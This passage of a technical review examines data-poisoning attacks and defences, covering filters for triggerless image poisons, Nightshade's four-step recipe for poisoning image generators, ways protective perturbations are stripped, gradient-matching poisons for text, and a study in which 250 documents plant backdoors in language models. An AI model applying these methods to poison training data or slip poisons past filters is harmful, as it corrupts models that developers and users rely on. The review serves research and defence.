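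Filters for triggerless attacks have had less adaptive testing than the five filters in the 2018 study. Aghakhani and colleagues came close to an adaptive test of deep k-NN by raising the number of poisons until the filter's vote failed. But they didn't redesign the poisons, and an attacker can't always control that many images.

Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about EPIC, but their main test uses gradient matching poisons from a public benchmark, which were not designed with EPIC in mind. They discuss adaptive attacks but don't test any. An attacker would need effective poisons whose gradients form clusters, and they expect that keeping the gradients similar throughout training would take too much computation and might weaken the attack. They also argue that choosing similar base images isn't enough, because the loss can change differently around each one. They leave a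 more careful choice of base images to future work.

Souri and colleagues later generated base images to suit each target, aiming to make the poisons stronger rather than to cluster them. But if the poisons' gradients all match the target's closely enough, they must also resemble one another. Poisons made from generated base images would therefore be a useful test of EPIC's assumption that effective poisons become isolated.

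De-Pois, SAGE and Meta-Sift all use or select verified examples. Anani and colleagues got past De-Pois, and SAGE's developers tested no adaptive attacks. Meta-Sift withstood its developers' adaptive attacks, but in the one test with correctly labelled poisons, the changes meant to hide the poisons also ruined the attack. That result fits the argument that hiding poisons weakens the attack, although this attack was a backdoor, which relies on a trigger.

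### When poisoning leaves no spectral trace

The theoretical paper *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, February 2026) identifies conditions under which one kind of trace left by poisons disappears. It studies backdoor attacks that use a group of nearly identical, wrongly labelled poisons. The analysis uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts an input's label from its similarity to the training samples and can model very wide neural networks.

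The trace is in the input curvature, which describes how sharply the trained model's loss bends as the input changes. Let $\Delta f$ be the change that the poisons cause in the model's output for an input with the trigger, and $d$ the distance between that input and the poisons. If similarity falls off with distance along a bell curve of width $\ell$, the poisons add a spike to the curvature of size

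$$\Lambda=\frac{d^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

If the poisons are ten times closer to the triggered input and have the same effect on the output, the spike is a hundred times smaller. Poisons very close to the triggered input can therefore have a large effect while their spike is too small to distinguish from the model's normal curvature. In a linear model, similarity doesn't fall off this way, so the spike doesn't vanish.

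The paper describes such poisons as provably invisible to spectral methods, but the proof covers only methods based on input curvature. Spectral Signatures uses variation in the training samples' features instead, so the theorem doesn't show that it would fail. Granziol's measurements suggest that a filter based on distance from the class centre would have difficulty detecting the poisons. In a CIFAR-10 test with 1% poisons, the clean images of the attacker's chosen class had a typical (root-mean-square) distance of 2.2 from their centre in feature space. By the same measure, the figures for triggered images from the other nine classes work out at between 1.5 and 2.5.

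Neither the theory nor the experiments address triggerless attacks. The formula might apply to Feature Collision in transfer learning, because its poisons also lie close to the input they are meant to affect and have the label the attacker wants. Applying it would mean replacing the triggered input with the target and measuring distances in the fixed features. The formula is less likely to apply to gradient matching, because those poisons need not lie near the target or near one another.

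In deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, backdoors began to work at smaller poison budgets than were needed to make the trigger visible in the curvature. Granziol also tested a defence that penalises a model for reacting strongly to small input changes. In one test with 2% poisons, the strongest penalty reduced the attack success rate to 6.63%, with an accuracy of 75.17%. Training five times as long raised the accuracy to 79.05% but also raised the attack success rate to 70.68%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have produced the first networks immune to data poisoning.

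## Poisoned data for image generators and language models

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion generates a picture from a written prompt. Developers train these models on captioned pictures, mostly from the web, so attackers can poison the data much as they would a classifier's. The attacker tries to change what the model generates for a given word, since the model doesn't assign labels.

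### Nightshade

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that makes an image generator draw, for example, cats when a prompt mentions dogs. They released it as an app for artists who want to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. The attack doesn't need a trigger, because people write "dog" in ordinary prompts. But it is less precise than a triggerless attack on a classifier, because it affects every prompt that contains the word.

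The attacker makes the poisons in four steps:

1. Collect captioned photographs of dogs and choose some whose captions are closest in meaning to "dog".
2. Use a public text-to-image model to generate a picture of a cat, called an anchor, for each photograph.
3. Change the pixels of each dog photograph until its features resemble those of its anchor.
4. Put the altered photographs online with their original captions.

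Step 3 matches features as Feature Collision does, but uses the anchor in place of the target. It penalises changes above a set value of LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Each poison took about 94 seconds to compute on a graphics processor.

The same kind of poison also works on image generators, which learn to go from words to features rather than from features to labels as a classifier does. A dog photograph with a cat's features therefore teaches a generator to produce a cat's features for the word "dog".

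Stable Diffusion works on compressed versions of images, which a separate network computes. An attacker who has that network can compute these features exactly, as in transfer learning. In the main tests, the attacker had a clean copy of the victim's model. When the attacker used a different model, attacks with 200 poisons still succeeded 72% to 90% of the time.

### How many poisons Nightshade needs

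Shan and colleagues first tried captioning pictures of cats as dogs, which took 500 to 1,000 poisons to work well. Nightshade needed about 100. Its success rate was 70% to 80% with 50 poisons and above 84% with 200. These rates are the share of generated pictures that an automatic classifier assigned to any concept other than the one in the prompt, so a dog too distorted to recognise counts as a success even if it doesn't look like a cat. For clean models, the share was less than 8%.

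Matching features explains only part of the improvement. When the team adapted Glaze, an earlier tool that also shifts an image's features, the attack needed 800 poisons. They attribute Nightshade's strength to the consistency of its poisons, which all push the model in a similar direction because their captions focus on one concept and their anchors are typical pictures of another.

It is also less surprising that a hundred poisons can work when there are so few clean pictures of the same subject. Three of the four victims were pretrained models that the team updated with 100,000 new pictures. About 0.1% of captions in such datasets mention dogs, so an update would contain roughly 100 clean dog pictures, about as many as there were poisons.

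The fourth model was trained from scratch on a million pictures. The number of poisons needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and was on average about 2% of it. LAION-Aesthetic, a common training set, has 600 million captioned pictures, and about 600,000 of the captions would mention dogs. If the 2% figure held at that scale, an attack on the concept of dogs in a model trained from scratch would need at least 12,000 poisons.

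Nightshade's effects also spread to related words, so a model poisoned on "dog" also produces wrong images for "puppy" or "husky". With 100 poisoned samples against one version of Stable Diffusion, the success rate was 85% for the poisoned concept, 76% for its closest neighbours and 5% for distant concepts. A developer who tried a few prompts about dogs would probably notice the problem.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that how hard it is to attack a generator depends on the images, as it does with classifiers. They tested an attack in which a model learns the style of a copyrighted picture from a disguised image that the attacker makes from a different base image. The attack worked less well the more they blurred the base image, and it failed on a copyrighted picture with a simpler layout. They judged the results by eye on very few images, so the evidence is preliminary.

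### What filters caught

Shan and colleagues tested several defences. They used 300 poisoned samples per concept in the first three tests below, and poisoned 1% of the data in the last.

| Defence | Poisons found | Clean images wrongly flagged | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove images with high loss | 47% | 10% | Under 5% |
| Remove images that don't match their captions | 47% | 10% | Under 4% |
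| Replace every caption with an automatic one | – | – | Under 6% |
| Look for outliers among gradients | Under 32% | 10% | – |

The first two filters left 159 of the 300 poisons, still more than the attack needs. A test with 100 poisons would have been harder for the attacker, because the same filters would have left only about 53.

In practice, the filters would also discard far more clean data than the paper's precision figures suggest. The paper reports 73% precision for the loss filter and 63% for the caption filter. Given the recall and error rates in the table, poisons must have made up about 36% and 27% of the test data, respectively. If there were 300 poisons among 100,000 pictures, either filter would remove about 141 poisons and 10,000 clean pictures, a precision of 1.4%.

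The caption filter was much better at finding cats captioned as dogs, catching 89% of them. It uses a separate model to score how well each picture matches its caption. Nightshade's pixel changes alter the generator's features but have little effect on the filter's, so the filter still matches a Nightshade poison to the caption "dog". Automatic captioning fails for the same reason, since the captioning model often writes "dog" again. Shan and colleagues suggest that a filter with features closer to the generator's might do better, but they didn't test one.

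This limitation would also apply to deep k-NN, which compares a sample's label with those of its neighbours. If deep k-NN used the generator's features, Nightshade's poisons should lie among pictures captioned "cat", and the filter might catch them. EPIC seems less promising because it removes samples with isolated gradients, and Nightshade's poisons are designed to have similar gradients. Spectral Signatures might work better because it looks for a shared shift. Shan and colleagues did not test any of these three filters.

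### LightShed

Nightshade and Glaze are public, so anyone can run them on clean pictures to make as many known poisons as they like. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) takes advantage of this. SAGE also relies on known poisons, but its defender has to find them in the training data, which is much harder.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes how LightShed trains on pairs of clean and protected images. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs something from the compressed version, learns to output only the changes that the tool made. LightShed can then process a new image $x$ as follows:

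1. Estimate the changes, $\hat\delta$.
2. Compute the entropy of $\hat\delta$, which measures how varied its values are. A blank estimate has an entropy of zero.
3. If the entropy is above a threshold, flag the image as protected.
4. Subtract the estimate to get a cleaned image, $x-\hat\delta$.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. A single trained model could also recognise the output of several tools. They call LightShed an attack because it removes a protection that artists chose to apply. According to the LightShed project page, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times in total.

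LightShed can succeed where outlier filters do poorly because it recognises marks it has learned from examples, so the poisons don't have to be unusual compared with other pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) examined how LightShed represents 36 images, made from nine originals with and without Glaze and Nightshade. The representations grouped mainly by what the pictures showed, and the protection made smaller differences. A filter that looked for a separate cluster of poisons could therefore miss them. Applying both tools to one picture made the changes easier to detect. Nine originals is a small sample, but the finding helps explain why a trained detector can easily find poisons that are hard to find as outliers.

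The detection rate applies to tools that the defender can run. An attacker with a private method would not supply training examples, so LightShed might not recognise the changes. Noisy Upscaling, another way to remove protection, does not need such examples. It adds random noise to an image and then rebuilds the image with a model made for enlarging pictures. The defender can apply it to every image without knowing which ones are poisoned.

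### Why text is harder to poison subtly

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. A pixel can change by 8/255 without anyone noticing, but changing a token means replacing it with a different one. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" may change only one token, yet it reverses the meaning. Text therefore has no obvious equivalent of the perturbation budget, and the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether a reader would notice.

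Discrete tokens also make poisons harder to compute, because gradient matching makes small changes to pixels that can't be made to tokens. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each position in the text a set of probabilities over all the tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, so the attacker can feed it an average of these lists weighted by the probabilities, such as 70% "ship" and 30% "boat". The attacker gradually adjusts the probabilities to match the desired gradient, then uses them to draw actual tokens.

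The method helps dataset owners find out whether someone has trained a model on their text. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and computes poisons whose gradients match the gradient of that pair. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data. If a model later ranks the secret response among its most likely answers to the prompt, it probably trained on the poisons.

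In one test, the team used four secrets, each with a one-token response. They trained a model with 360 million parameters (adjustable weights) on 5 billion tokens, of which 0.003%, or about 150,000, were poisoned. The chance that a clean model would match the secrets as well as the poisoned one did was about $10^{-14}$. For comparison, a given token has a 20 in 49,136 chance of being among a model's top 20 answers by luck, and the chance of this for all four secrets is about $3\times10^{-14}$.

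This is good evidence that gradient matching can work on text, for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But the test is easier than making a model give a wrong answer to an ordinary question. The response only has to be among the top 20 answers, and the prompt is nonsense, so no clean text teaches the model a different answer. The matching objective also does nothing to keep the poisons readable, so a filter that removes low-quality text might catch them.

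Otherwise, there seems to be little evidence on triggerless attacks against language models. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some text attacks use a concept already present in natural data instead of an explicit trigger. The tests of *GradSentry* and *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* didn't cover triggerless attacks on a single input.

### The 250-document result

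*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent study of poisoned language models, is about a backdoor. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The models were meant to write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

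The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of tokens fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but the number of documents needed hardly changed. The team saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, and with one added during fine-tuning that makes it comply with harmful requests.

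This does not show that a triggerless attack needs a constant number of poisons. The count was probably constant because a trigger phrase rarely or never occurs in clean text, so adding clean text does little to weaken the association. In a triggerless attack, clean samples similar to the target teach the model the right answer, and a larger dataset usually contains more of them. Nightshade fits this explanation, since it needed more poisons when there was more clean data about the concept. The attacker in the 250-document study could also write anything in the poisons, including the exact behaviour the model was meant to learn.

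### Findings from classifiers that remain untested

*Nightshade* confirms that feature matching works on image generators, that the poisons can transfer to other models, and that a filter can remove nearly half of them without stopping the attack. But Shan and colleagues didn't look for the smallest effective subset of their poisons, so the finding that 40 of 500 poisons can be enough has no equivalent for generators. They also didn't redesign the poisons to evade each filter, which was unnecessary because the filters performed poorly. *Winter Soldier* extends gradient matching to small language models.

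For language models, no one appears to have run even the basic comparison of aiming the same triggerless poisons at an ordinary prompt with and without an outlier filter. Researchers would first have to decide what counts as a small change to a document. They could ask readers to pick out the poisons, as Zeng and colleagues did with images, or limit how improbable the altered text is under a language model.
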